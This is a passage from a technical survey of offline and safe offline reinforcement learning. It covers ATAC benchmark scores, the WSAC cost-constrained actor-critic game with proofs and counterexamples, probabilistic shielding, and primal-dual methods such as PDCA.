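|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 102.8 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 39.7 | 97.9 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| Hammer, expert | 96.3 | 126.9 | 128.4 | 99.2 | 125.6 |
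| Pen, cloned | 107.7 | 43.7 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 56.9 |
| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

ATAC's last policy beat the behaviour policy on all 12 robot-locomotion datasets and two of the four expert hand datasets. ATAC was among the strongest methods of its time, though not on every dataset. On the medium hopper data, using the best checkpoint instead of the last policy raised the score by 17 points and moved ATAC from below three of the competing methods to above all of them. The theory gives no guarantee for either the last policy or a selected checkpoint.

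On all eight human and cloned datasets, even the best checkpoint with the best $\beta$ scored below the behaviour policy $\mu$, which the policy class probably does not contain.

The most direct check of the guarantee compares $\mu$ with policies from most of training, across all runs and all tested values of $\beta$. On the medium hopper data, at least 90% of the policies beat $\mu$ by about 20% or more. On the replay data from the walking robot, the median policy scored more than four times as much as $\mu$, but about 30% of policies scored nearly 100% below it. On the expert hammer data, the median policy scored about 60% below $\mu$. Some of these failures come from very large $\beta$, where the theory does not rule them out, and others from policies that were still training. Someone tuning $\beta$ on a real system could still encounter them, although starting from $\beta=0$ lowers the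 risk.

### How such methods compare now

Researchers commonly chose settings in the simulator, which makes published scores hard to compare. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) re-tested ten offline methods in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counting every test run. For each method they trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies, tries them one episode at a time and deploys the one that seems best.

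No method scored highest on all nine datasets. ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall. ReBRAC adds an imitation term to an ordinary actor-critic method, and IQL imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Outside the locomotion tasks, three model-based methods did no better than plain imitation. The test did not include ATAC.

Anyone who tunes ATAC by raising $\beta$ until performance drops may find the drop hard to detect from a handful of runs. Some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher best return, and they could look like the best choice after a few episodes. On one dataset, a few more test runs at first made the user more likely to pick such a policy. On a real system, each test run also carries a risk.

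ATAC's 2022 scores are still fairly competitive. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 13 methods, not including ATAC, with average locomotion scores from 52.0 to 92.8. ATAC's final policies average 88.0 on the standard nine locomotion datasets, which would place it fifth. The comparison is rough, because the methods were tuned to different degrees and ATAC's figures are medians.

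The methods at the top of that list use diffusion or flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a learned transformation. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a flow policy and tests it on both D4RL and OGBench, a newer and harder set of tasks. Unlike a single bell curve, such a policy can represent a choice between steering left and steering right, so the class of such policies might come closer to containing $\mu$ when the data come from people. But the guarantees in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* require explicit action probabilities, and the paper leaves diffusion policies as an open problem.

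## 2024: a second follower for the cost

In the ATAC game, a policy that gets more reward by taking more risks counts as an improvement, because the only critic estimates reward. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for offline CMDPs* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second critic that estimates cost. The first version kept ATAC's squared Bellman error and its $N^{-1/3}$ rate. The revised algorithm, Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), uses the average Bellman error from A-Crab and achieves a rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

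### One critic for reward, one for cost

As before, $L(\pi,f)$ is the average of $f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)$ over the data. Write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, and $\mathcal E_r$ and $\mathcal E_c$ for the average Bellman errors of the reward and cost critics. In the WSAC game, the leader solves

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;L(\pi,f_r^\pi)-\lambda\big[L(\pi,f_c^\pi)\big]_+,$$

and the two followers respond with

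$$f_r^\pi\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_r(\pi,f),\qquad f_c^\pi\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal G}\;-\lambda L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_c(\pi,f).$$

The reward critic is the follower from the ATAC game. It understates the policy's gain over the behaviour policy $\mu$ as much as it can while still fitting the data. The cost critic comes from its own class $\mathcal G$ and overstates the policy's extra cost.

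The leader's payoff includes a rectified penalty, which applies only when the policy's estimated cost is higher than $\mu$'s. Suppose a policy's estimated gain is 0.05 and its estimated extra cost is 0.02. With $\lambda=10$ its payoff is $0.05-0.20=-0.15$, so the leader prefers $\mu$, whose payoff is zero. If the policy's estimated cost were instead 0.02 lower than $\mu$'s, its payoff would be 0.05, because the penalty would be zero and a lower cost earns no bonus.

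The theory assumes a fixed penalty $\lambda$. Wei and colleagues conjecture that adjusting it as a Lagrange multiplier requires data on every candidate policy. The two followers also respond separately, so their critics may describe incompatible environments, which can make the leader more cautious than necessary.

### Why reward does not fall and cost hardly rises

Assume that $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ contain the true reward and cost value functions of every candidate policy, and that $\Pi$ contains $\mu$. Wei and colleagues prove that, for unlimited data and any $\beta\ge0$ and $\lambda>0$,

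$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu),\qquad [J_c(\hat\pi)]_+\le[J_c(\mu)]_++\frac1\lambda.$$

For reward, the earlier argument still applies and gives $L(\pi,f_r^\pi)\le J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)$. For cost, compare the follower's critic with the true value function, whose Bellman error is zero:

$$-\lambda L(\pi,f_c^\pi)\le-\lambda L(\pi,f_c^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal E_c(\pi,f_c^\pi)\le-\lambda L(\pi,Q_c^\pi)=-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-J_c(\mu)\big).$$

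The last equality is the performance difference lemma. Dividing by $-\lambda$ shows that the critic never understates the extra cost: $L(\pi,f_c^\pi)\ge J_c(\pi)-J_c(\mu)$. Taking positive parts preserves this inequality, so the leader's payoff $U(\pi)$ satisfies

$$U(\pi)\le J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)-\lambda\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\mu)\big]_+.$$

At $\pi=\mu$ both $L$ terms are zero for every pair of critics, so $U(\mu)=0$. The leader could have chosen $\mu$, so $U(\hat\pi)\ge0$ and therefore

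$$\lambda\big[J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\mu)\big]_+\le J_r(\hat\pi)-J_r(\mu)\le1.$$

The left side is never negative, which proves the claim about reward. Dividing by $\lambda$ bounds the extra cost by $1/\lambda$, and the inequality $[x]_+\le[y]_++[x-y]_+$ turns this into the claim about cost. The published proof has an extra step involving the cost critic's Bellman error. That step can fail when the policy's cost is below $\mu$, but the proof's conclusion is still correct.

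The last display implies a stronger bound than the theorem states, because each unit of extra cost must bring at least $\lambda$ units of extra reward. If $\mu$ already earns 0.8, no policy can gain more than 0.2, so with $\lambda=10$ the extra cost is at most 0.02 instead of the theorem's 0.1.

Wei and colleagues call this property safe robust policy improvement. The learned policy is no worse than $\mu$ in reward, and at most slightly worse in cost, over a wide range of settings. They have in mind data from a human driver who already drives safely.

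### How large the penalty must be

The delivery vehicle from the earlier example chose slow on 80% of recorded trips, for a reward of 0.5, and medium on 20%, for a reward of 0.8. Each trip also has a risk cost. After subtracting the limit, the cost is −0.1 for a slow trip and 0.4 for a medium one, so the behaviour policy has an average cost of exactly zero, and no policy that stays within the limit earns a higher reward.

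Suppose both critics are exact. Moving probability $k$ from slow to medium raises reward by $0.3k$ and cost by $0.5k$, so the leader's payoff is $(0.3-0.5\lambda)k$ for positive $k$. The policy therefore stays at $\mu$ ($k=0$) if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6 and moves all the way to medium if $\lambda$ is below 0.6. At $\lambda=0.3$, its reward is 0.80 and its cost exceeds the limit by 0.4.

The theorem still holds at $\lambda=0.3$ because it allows an extra cost of up to 3.3, and costs never exceed 1. The useful threshold of 0.6 is the extra reward gained per unit of extra cost in this problem. A user would not normally know this rate, so the safe choice is to set $\lambda$ high. Setting $\lambda=100$ limits the extra cost to 0.01 without requiring any knowledge of the problem.

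However, raising $\lambda$ while $\beta$ stays fixed lets the cost critic depart further from the data. Dividing the critic's objective by $\lambda$ shows that its effective consistency weight is $\beta/\lambda$. Almost any change to the policy can then look dangerous, and the leader's best choice approaches imitation of $\mu$. Keeping the cost critic accurate requires a separate consistency weight that grows with $\lambda$.

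### Relative safety

Now suppose the operator tightens the limit by 0.05, which raises both net costs by 0.05.

| Policy | Probability of medium | Reward | Cost, old limit | Cost, new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Mostly slow | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always medium | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The behaviour policy $\mu$ now breaks the limit by 0.05, and the first two policies in the table stay within it. But the leader's payoff has not changed, because it depends only on the difference in cost between the new policy and $\mu$. For $\lambda$ above 0.6, the learned policy is still $\mu$, which breaks the limit.

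This happens in every problem. Changing the limit shifts the value of every action by the same constant, which cancels in $f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)$, so the limit has no effect on the solution of the game. The theorem guarantees relative safety, meaning a cost close to that of $\mu$. This implies absolute safety only if $\mu$ is itself safe.

A better algorithm could not add absolute safety to the same guarantee, because every policy that meets the new limit earns at most 0.53, while $\mu$ earns 0.56. A learner has to give up either meeting the limit or earning at least as much as $\mu$.

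One way to restore the limit is to penalise the policy's estimated total cost instead of its extra cost over $\mu$. With exact critics and $\lambda$ above 0.6, the leader then chooses the mostly slow policy. Wei and colleagues motivate their method with a similar penalty on the estimated cost at the starting state, before switching to the comparison with $\mu$. When the penalty is on total cost, the payoff of $\mu$ is no longer zero for every critic, so the proof, which starts from that fact, no longer applies.

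A small change would restore it when $\mu$ is safe. The average recorded cost estimates $J_c(\mu)$ directly, so one could replace the penalty with $\lambda[J_c(\mu)+L(\pi,f_c^\pi)]_+$. If $J_c(\mu)\le0$, the payoff of $\mu$ is again zero, and the same proof gives $J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu)$ and $J_c(\hat\pi)\le1/\lambda$. The policy could then also incur more cost than $\mu$, up to the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps an absolute limit by solving a minimax problem with an offline learner and online optimisation.

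### A safe reference policy

WSAC lets the user supply a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$ in place of $\mu$. In the vehicle example, the operator could choose the mostly slow policy. The learned policy then stays at that policy for $\lambda$ above 0.6 and meets the new limit. It earns 0.53, the most the limit allows.

The reference also determines how much reward the learner gives up. If the operator chooses always slow as the reference, the learned policy stays at always slow, because the penalty starts at that policy's cost of −0.05 instead of at the limit. The policy earns 0.50 and leaves 0.05 of permitted cost unused.

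This repair assumes that a safe policy is already available. Wei and colleagues note that engineers in networking, scheduling and control often have one. When there is none, they suggest estimating a reference policy from the data by counting how often each action occurs in each state, and choosing actions uniformly at random in states missing from the data. But this estimate reproduces $\mu$, including any violation of the limit. Imitating only the safe trajectories is a more promising way to get a reference policy, although it broke the limit in one of the benchmark results below.

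The data must also cover the reference policy. The mostly slow policy uses slow on 90% of trips and medium on 10%, so its largest density ratio is $0.9/0.8\approx1.1$. The data would not cover a reference policy that avoids danger by taking a detour absent from the recorded trips.

### The guarantees with $N$ records

WSAC alternates critic fits with a no-regret policy update, as ATAC does, and returns the uniform mixture $\bar\pi$ of its $K$ policies. Its main theorem compares this mixture with a reference policy in $\Pi$. It assumes independent records and approximate realisability for reward and cost with error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. Like A-Crab, WSAC replaces the completeness assumption with a class $\Omega$ of weights that contains 1 and the density ratio $d^{\pi_{\rm ref}}/\mu$.

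Let $C_2$ bound the root-mean-square size of the weights on the data, let $B$ bound their largest value, and let $\Lambda=\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G||\Pi||\Omega|/\delta)$. The sampling error is

$$\varepsilon_{\rm stat}=V_{\max}C_2\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{N}}+\frac{V_{\max}B\Lambda}{N}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_r(\pi_{\rm ref})-J_r(\bar\pi)\le\varepsilon_{\rm opt}+O\big(\varepsilon_{\rm stat}+C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}\big),$$

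$$J_c(\bar\pi)-J_c(\pi_{\rm ref})\le\varepsilon_{\rm opt}+\frac{V_{\max}}{\lambda}+O\big(\varepsilon_{\rm stat}+C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$ is the average regret of the policy update against the reference. If the reference is the best safe policy, the theorem says that WSAC approaches it at the rate $N^{-1/2}$, given data that cover this one policy. A second theorem states the same bounds with $\mu$ as the reference. The density ratio of $\mu$ is 1 everywhere, so the coverage condition then holds automatically.

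The $V_{\max}$ in the penalty term makes these bounds looser than necessary. With $\gamma=0.99$, it turns the earlier $1/\lambda$ into $100/\lambda$. The proof uses $V_{\max}$ to bound the reward critic's estimate of the learned policies' gain. But the reward critic keeps this estimate at or below the true gain, apart from sampling and approximation error, and the true gain is at most 1. The term can therefore be reduced to about $1/\lambda$.

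### Which consistency weights the theorems allow

For a general reference policy, the conference version of the paper states the main theorem for any $\beta>0$, and the revised version states it for $\beta=2$. The proof for reward uses $\beta=2$, as for A-Crab, so that the follower's penalty cancels both Bellman-error terms.

The cost bound needs a further correction. Its only proof in the paper is a reference to "a similar argument". When that argument is written out, the cost critic's penalty cancels the same two terms only if the penalty's weight is at least $2\lambda$, because the critic's objective multiplies $L$ by $\lambda$.

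The bound can fail with a weight of 2. Suppose half the records contain a cautious action with reward 0 and cost −1, and half contain a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1. The reference is always cautious, and $\lambda=100$. Once the policy is cautious slightly more often than $\mu$, the cost critic can make the policy look worse by rating caution as the more costly action. This removes the penalty on risk, so the higher reward moves the policy back towards $\mu$. The policy ends up within about one percentage point of $\mu$, with a cost near 0 instead of the reference's −1. The theorem allows an excess of only 0.01, plus errors that vanish with more data and more rounds. Giving the cost critic its own weight of $2\lambda$ removes the problem without increasing the order of the sampling error.

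When the reference is $\mu$, the two Bellman-error terms cancel for any critic, so no minimum weight is necessary. The question is instead how large $\beta$ may be. The theorem says $\beta\ge0$, the accompanying text says $\beta=o(\sqrt N)$, and the proof ends with an error of

$$(\beta+1)\big(\varepsilon_{\rm stat}+C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}\big).$$

These statements agree when $\beta$ is fixed, because the order notation can absorb it as a constant. If $\beta$ grows with the dataset, it must grow more slowly than $\sqrt N$ for the sampling error to vanish. With imperfect critic classes, $\beta$ also magnifies the approximation error, as in ATAC.

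### A penalty on each action

The policy update in the theoretical algorithm does not use the game's penalty. In round $k$ it gives the no-regret oracle one score for each action,

$$h_k(s,a)=f_r^k(s,a)-\lambda\big[f_c^k(s,a)-f_c^k(s,\pi_{\rm ref})\big]_+.$$

Combining reward and cost in one score avoids a difficulty that Wei and colleagues raised in their first version. Ideally, the oracle would have low regret for reward and for cost separately, whatever critics it faces, but they say that whether such an oracle exists is an open problem.

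The new score penalises every action whose cost is higher than the reference policy's average. A reference policy that randomises between low-cost and high-cost actions therefore incurs a penalty when compared with itself. The proof treats this penalty as zero, which is correct only if the reference policy is deterministic or if the actions it randomises between in each state have the same estimated cost.

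The difference matters in the vehicle example with the original limit, where $\mu$ is the reference and has an average cost of zero. Medium has a cost 0.4 above this average. With exact critics and $\lambda=1$, its score is $0.8-0.4=0.4$, compared with 0.5 for slow. The update therefore converges to always slow, which has a reward of 0.50, compared with 0.56 for $\mu$. More data and more rounds do not close this gap. For $\lambda$ below 0.75, the update converges to always medium and breaks the limit. The game itself would keep the policy at $\mu$ for any $\lambda$ above 0.6.

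Penalising the policy's average cost in each state solves this. It makes the penalised value a concave function of the action probabilities, so the oracle can use its slope. The score becomes $f_r^k(s,a)-\lambda f_c^k(s,a)$ in states where the current policy looks more costly than the reference, and $f_r^k(s,a)$ elsewhere. Low regret on these slopes implies low regret on the penalised value. In the vehicle example, this update raises the probability of medium until the cost reaches that of $\mu$, then lowers the probability again, so the policy stays close to $\mu$.

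Even this version is stricter than the game. A policy might drive faster than $\mu$ in clear weather and slower in fog, with the same total cost. The game does not penalise this policy because it averages over all recorded states, but a penalty applied in each state penalises the extra cost in clear weather.

### What a large penalty does to regret

The definition of the oracle assumes scores between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The penalised score has a wider range. Two cost values can differ by $2V_{\max}$, so the score lies between $-2\lambda V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, and the exponential update has an average regret of order

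$$\varepsilon_{\rm opt}\sim(1+2\lambda)\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{K}}.$$

The number of rounds needed for a given regret therefore grows like $(1+2\lambda)^2$. A large $\lambda$ tightens the cost bound but slows the approach to the reference's reward.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten actions, ATAC needs at least a million rounds to bring its regret below 0.1. WSAC needs $\lambda=1000$ to make $V_{\max}/\lambda$ equal to 0.1, which multiplies the number of rounds by about four million, into the trillions. With the tighter term $1/\lambda$, $\lambda=10$ is enough and the factor falls to 441, but WSAC still needs hundreds of millions of rounds, each with two fully fitted critics.

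The effect on cost is milder. Dividing the regret inequality by $\lambda$ gives a cost error of $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}/\lambda$, which does not grow with $\lambda$. The paper states the weaker bound $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$. Judging by these bounds, a user who stops training early with a large $\lambda$ would expect to lose reward before safety.

### WSAC with neural networks

The practical version of WSAC penalises the average extra cost over a batch of 512 records, as in the game, so it avoids the problem with separate actions. But it departs from the theory by using a squared Bellman error, which Wei and colleagues justify by restricting each weight to zero or a constant. That restriction does not turn an average error into a squared one, so the experiments test an algorithm closer to the first version.

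The penalty $\lambda$ also rises during training, from 1 to at most 20. The consistency weight is 10 to 12 for the reward critic and 30 to 38 for the cost critic. A further setting, which has no counterpart in the theory, raises the cost estimate during policy updates to reduce the risk of unsafe behaviour.

Wei and colleagues tested this version on four simulated tasks. In BallCircle and CarCircle, a ball or a car earns reward for moving fast around a circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. In PointButton, a small robot must touch the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. In PointPush, it must push a box to a goal past hazards and pillars. Each result averages 20 test episodes and three training runs. The table lists reward first and then cost relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation. BCQL, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and CPQ, which penalises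 its value estimates, are earlier safe offline methods.

| Task | WSAC | CPQ | BCQL | Imitation of safe trajectories | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.75, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.70, 0.95 |
| CarCircle | 0.68, 0.59 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.79, 1.19 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.57, 1.43 |
| PointButton | 0.13, 0.67 | 0.43, 3.10 | 0.36, 1.76 | 0.12, 0.69 | 0.26, 1.75 |
| PointPush | 0.07, 0.52 | −0.01, 2.39 | 0.16, 1.01 | 0.20, 1.35 | 0.13, 0.67 |
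| Average | 0.41, 0.51 | 0.36, 1.63 | 0.51, 1.12 | 0.38, 0.80 | 0.42, 1.20 |

WSAC was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks, and its average cost was about half the limit. Among the other methods, BEARL exceeded the limit on three tasks and COptiDICE on all four. WSAC also had the highest reward of the safe methods on the first three tasks, but only by 0.01 or 0.02, differences too small to establish with three training runs. On PointPush, plain imitation was also safe and had nearly twice WSAC's reward.

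The results differ from what the theorem describes. Under the theorem, WSAC should get at least as much reward as the behaviour policy, whose performance imitation roughly indicates. On PointButton, WSAC got half as much reward as imitation, at well under half the cost. On CarCircle, it cut the cost from 1.43 to 0.59, although the game has no bonus for costs below those of $\mu$. The extra overestimate of cost may explain both results, but no experiment isolates its effect.

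In a second comparison, Wei and colleagues averaged the results over three cost limits for each task. WSAC was again safe on every task, with an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of 0.56. On PointButton, every other method exceeded the cost limit. On CarCircle, CPQ had a higher reward than WSAC (0.71 compared with 0.65) and a lower cost (0.33 compared with 0.55). On PointPush, five of the seven other methods were safe and had higher rewards than WSAC. One of them, a sequence model called the constrained decision transformer, had three times WSAC's reward at nearly the same cost.

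The game's solution does not depend on the limit, so any adjustment to the three limits would have to come from the other settings. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later addressed changing limits directly by conditioning the learner on the constraint.

### What the ablations tested

Wei and colleagues also removed the components of WSAC one at a time, on a small problem where the critic has a separate entry for each state-action pair and the cost limit is 0.1.

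| Version | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the no-regret update | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the rectified penalty | 0.014 | 0.788 |
| Without the Bellman-error penalty | 0.323 | 0.684 |

Only the Bellman-error penalty made a difference. Without it, the cost rose to more than three times the limit and the reward fell. The results do not support Wei and colleagues' claim that the rectified penalty helps the algorithm earn more reward without losing safety. The algorithm evidently did not need that penalty on this problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems where reward and cost conflict.

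A related test on small problems varied the quality of the behaviour policy $\mu$, which mixed an optimal policy with random actions. WSAC stayed within the limit even when $\mu$ did not. This result goes beyond the guarantee, probably because of how the data were designed. If the random actions cause the violations and also lower the reward, removing them improves both. The tightened limit in the vehicle example is harder to meet, because meeting it requires giving up reward.

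### Removing unsafe actions from the behaviour policy

When $\mu$ is unsafe and no safe reference exists, a learner needs some other information about danger. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) assume that the user knows which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are. They use this knowledge to build a shield, a rule that removes actions that are too risky.

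Galesloot and colleagues start from SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), a 2019 method that copies the baseline policy's probability for any state and action with too few records and improves the policy elsewhere. Like WSAC, SPIBB is unsafe when it falls back on an unsafe baseline. Galesloot and colleagues also cite a 2021 extension of SPIBB that adds constraints on expected cost in finite problems. Given that extension, Wei and colleagues' claim to the first guarantee of this kind in safe offline learning is most plausible for general function classes.

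The shield starts from a range for every transition probability. If the data contain $n$ records of an action in a state, the range extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error divided by the number of possible transitions. With high probability, all the ranges are correct at once. The algorithm then computes, for each action, the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst transition probabilities within the ranges and the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the action only if this probability exceeds $1-\theta$, for a risk threshold $\theta$ that the user chooses.

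Suppose there are 800 possible transitions, a permitted error of 0.1, and 50 records of an action that leads to an unsafe state 5% of the time. The range extends 0.31 above that rate, so the risk could be as high as 36%, and a shield with $\theta=0.2$ removes the action. With 5,000 records, the upper end of the range falls to about 8%, and the shield can allow the action.

The algorithm also applies the shield to the baseline, taking the probability assigned to forbidden actions and dividing it equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline. The original baseline no longer has to be safe, but improvement is guaranteed only over the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original. The tightened limit required the same choice for the vehicle, and here the algorithm gives up reward.

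Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded methods on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. The shielded versions generally did better with small datasets, especially in the worst 1% of runs. On the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs outperformed the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Most baselines were an equal mix of a sensible policy and random actions, so the shield had many actions to remove.

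The guarantee is absolute because it is defined by known unsafe states instead of the cost of $\mu$, but it covers each action separately and ignores risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of disaster and a safe continuation is available after it. A shield with $\theta=0.2$ can allow this action every time. A policy that takes it 100 times before reaching the target has a 63% chance of disaster, even though every action is within the threshold. A limit on expected total cost would count the risk of all 100 actions.

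The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one action within the threshold. If a state has none, the implementation allows the actions that come closest, and the stated level of safety no longer applies. Another difficulty in choosing $\theta$ is that, in some tests, the shielded baseline became worse as the dataset grew, because narrower ranges let more risky actions through the same threshold.

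## 2024 to 2026: do Lagrange-multiplier methods need more data?

WSAC applies a fixed penalty to extra cost. Most constrained reinforcement learning instead adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy is below it. Wei and colleagues avoided this approach because they conjectured that, offline, it needs data on every candidate policy. The conjecture is false, because some algorithms of this kind need data only on the best safe policy, although they have other requirements.

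### A game against a price

The adjustable charge is a Lagrange multiplier, or price. Methods that use one are called primal-dual. They treat the constrained problem as the game

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{0\le\lambda\le B}\;G(\pi,\lambda),\qquad G(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi).$$

The adversary's best reply is to set the Lagrange multiplier to its maximum, $B$, if the policy exceeds the limit, and to zero if the policy is strictly below it.

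For the delivery vehicle, a slow trip has reward 0.5 and cost −0.1, and a medium trip has reward 0.8 and cost 0.4. The best policy is always medium when the multiplier is below 0.6 and always slow when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every mixture of the two has a Lagrangian value of 0.56. The saddle point is a multiplier of 0.6 with medium on 20% of trips, which meets the cost limit exactly. Knowing the multiplier is not enough to identify this policy, since always medium does equally well at 0.6. Primal-dual methods therefore update the policy and the multiplier in response to each other over many rounds and return a mixture of all the policies along the way.

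The order of play doesn't matter here if two conditions hold. Policies must be open to mixing, and some policy $\pi_s$ must keep its cost at least $\kappa$ below the limit, which is known as Slater's condition. This margin also bounds the price $\lambda^\star$ at the saddle point. Since $J_r(\pi_s)+\lambda^\star\kappa\le G(\pi_s,\lambda^\star)\le J_r(\pi^\star)$, where $\pi^\star$ is the best safe policy,

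$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{J_r(\pi^\star)-J_r(\pi_s)}{\kappa}\le\frac1\kappa.$$

For the vehicle, the always-slow policy has a margin of 0.1, so the first bound is $(0.56-0.50)/0.1=0.6$, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The algorithms below usually set $B=1+1/\kappa$, so the user has to know the margin.

An adversary that picks the Lagrange multiplier sets the trade-off between reward and cost when both are known, while an adversary that picks the critic guards against uncertainty about them. If the values are exact, the multiplier alone solves the problem, and the second adversary has only one critic to choose. If the values are wrong, the multiplier can make things worse. Suppose the data contain no fast trips, and the fitted cost critic extrapolates a cost of −0.2 for them when the true cost is 0.9. Each increase in the multiplier then makes fast trips look better compared with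 slow ones. An offline method that uses a multiplier therefore still needs some protection against errors in its critics.

### Two early algorithms

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gave the first guarantee for a primal-dual method with function approximation on offline data. According to *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023), each round of that method first updates the multiplier $\lambda$ with a no-regret rule. It then computes a policy for that $\lambda$ by fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly refits a value function to one-step targets, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward.

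This procedure has no pessimism, so the data must cover whatever the maximisation might select. The analysis needs completeness and a density ratio that is bounded even for policies that switch between members of $\Pi$ from one step to the next.

The algorithm of Hong, Li and Tewari, PDCA, reverses the order. The policy moves first, using a no-regret oracle, and the price responds. Round $k$ starts with two pessimistic critics,

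$$f_k\in\arg\min_{f}\,L(\pi_k,f)+2\mathcal E_r(\pi_k,f),\qquad g_k\in\arg\min_{g}\,-L(\pi_k,g)+2\mathcal E_c(\pi_k,g),$$

where $L$ and the average Bellman errors $\mathcal E_r$ and $\mathcal E_c$ are those of the WSAC game. The price does not appear in the cost critic's objective, so a consistency weight of 2 is enough, whereas WSAC's needs to be $2\lambda$. A separate routine then produces an estimate $h_k$ of the policy's cost $J_c(\pi_k)$, aiming for accuracy instead of pessimism. The price becomes $B$ if $h_k>0$ and zero otherwise, and the oracle updates the policy with the score $f_k-\lambda_kg_k$.

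PDCA replaces completeness with realisability and a class of weights that contains the density ratio of $\pi^\star$. It still requires the root-mean-square density ratio to be at most some $C_2$ for every policy in $\Pi$. The returned mixture then comes within order $\epsilon$ of the best safe reward, and exceeds the cost limit by at most order $\epsilon$, given a number of records of order

$$\frac{C_2^2\,V_{\max}^2\,\Lambda}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2},$$

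where $\Lambda$ is again the logarithm of the class sizes divided by $\delta$. Compared with the 2019 bound, this saves a factor of $V_{\max}^6$, which is a trillion at $\gamma=0.99$.

Running PDCA with a slightly tighter limit makes the mixture meet the original limit exactly, using the same order of data. The behaviour policy does not have to be safe. The method still works without Slater's condition, but the data it needs then grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many records instead of four times as many.

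### Why PDCA needs the cost of every policy it tries

The proof has to show that no fixed price $\lambda$ between 0 and $B$ would have exposed a large shortfall. For $\pi^\star$ and any such $\lambda$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big[G(\pi^\star,\lambda_k)-G(\pi_k,\lambda)\big]=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\big[G(\pi^\star,\lambda_k)-G(\pi_k,\lambda_k)\big]}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\lambda-\lambda_k)J_c(\pi_k)}_{\text{price}}.$$

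Because $\pi^\star$ is safe, $G(\pi^\star,\lambda_k)\ge J_r(\pi^\star)$. If the right side is small, setting $\lambda=0$ shows that the mixture gets nearly as much reward as $\pi^\star$. Setting $\lambda=B$, together with the bound on $\lambda^\star$, shows that it nearly meets the limit.

The policy term compares each $\pi_k$ with $\pi^\star$. The pessimistic critics bound this term in the required direction, so data covering $\pi^\star$ are enough, as in A-Crab.

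The price term contains no comparison policy, only the true cost of $\pi_k$. The price rule guarantees $(\lambda-\lambda_k)h_k\le0$, because it picks the best reply to the estimate. What remains is

$$(\lambda-\lambda_k)J_c(\pi_k)\le(\lambda-\lambda_k)\big(J_c(\pi_k)-h_k\big)\le B\,\big|J_c(\pi_k)-h_k\big|.$$

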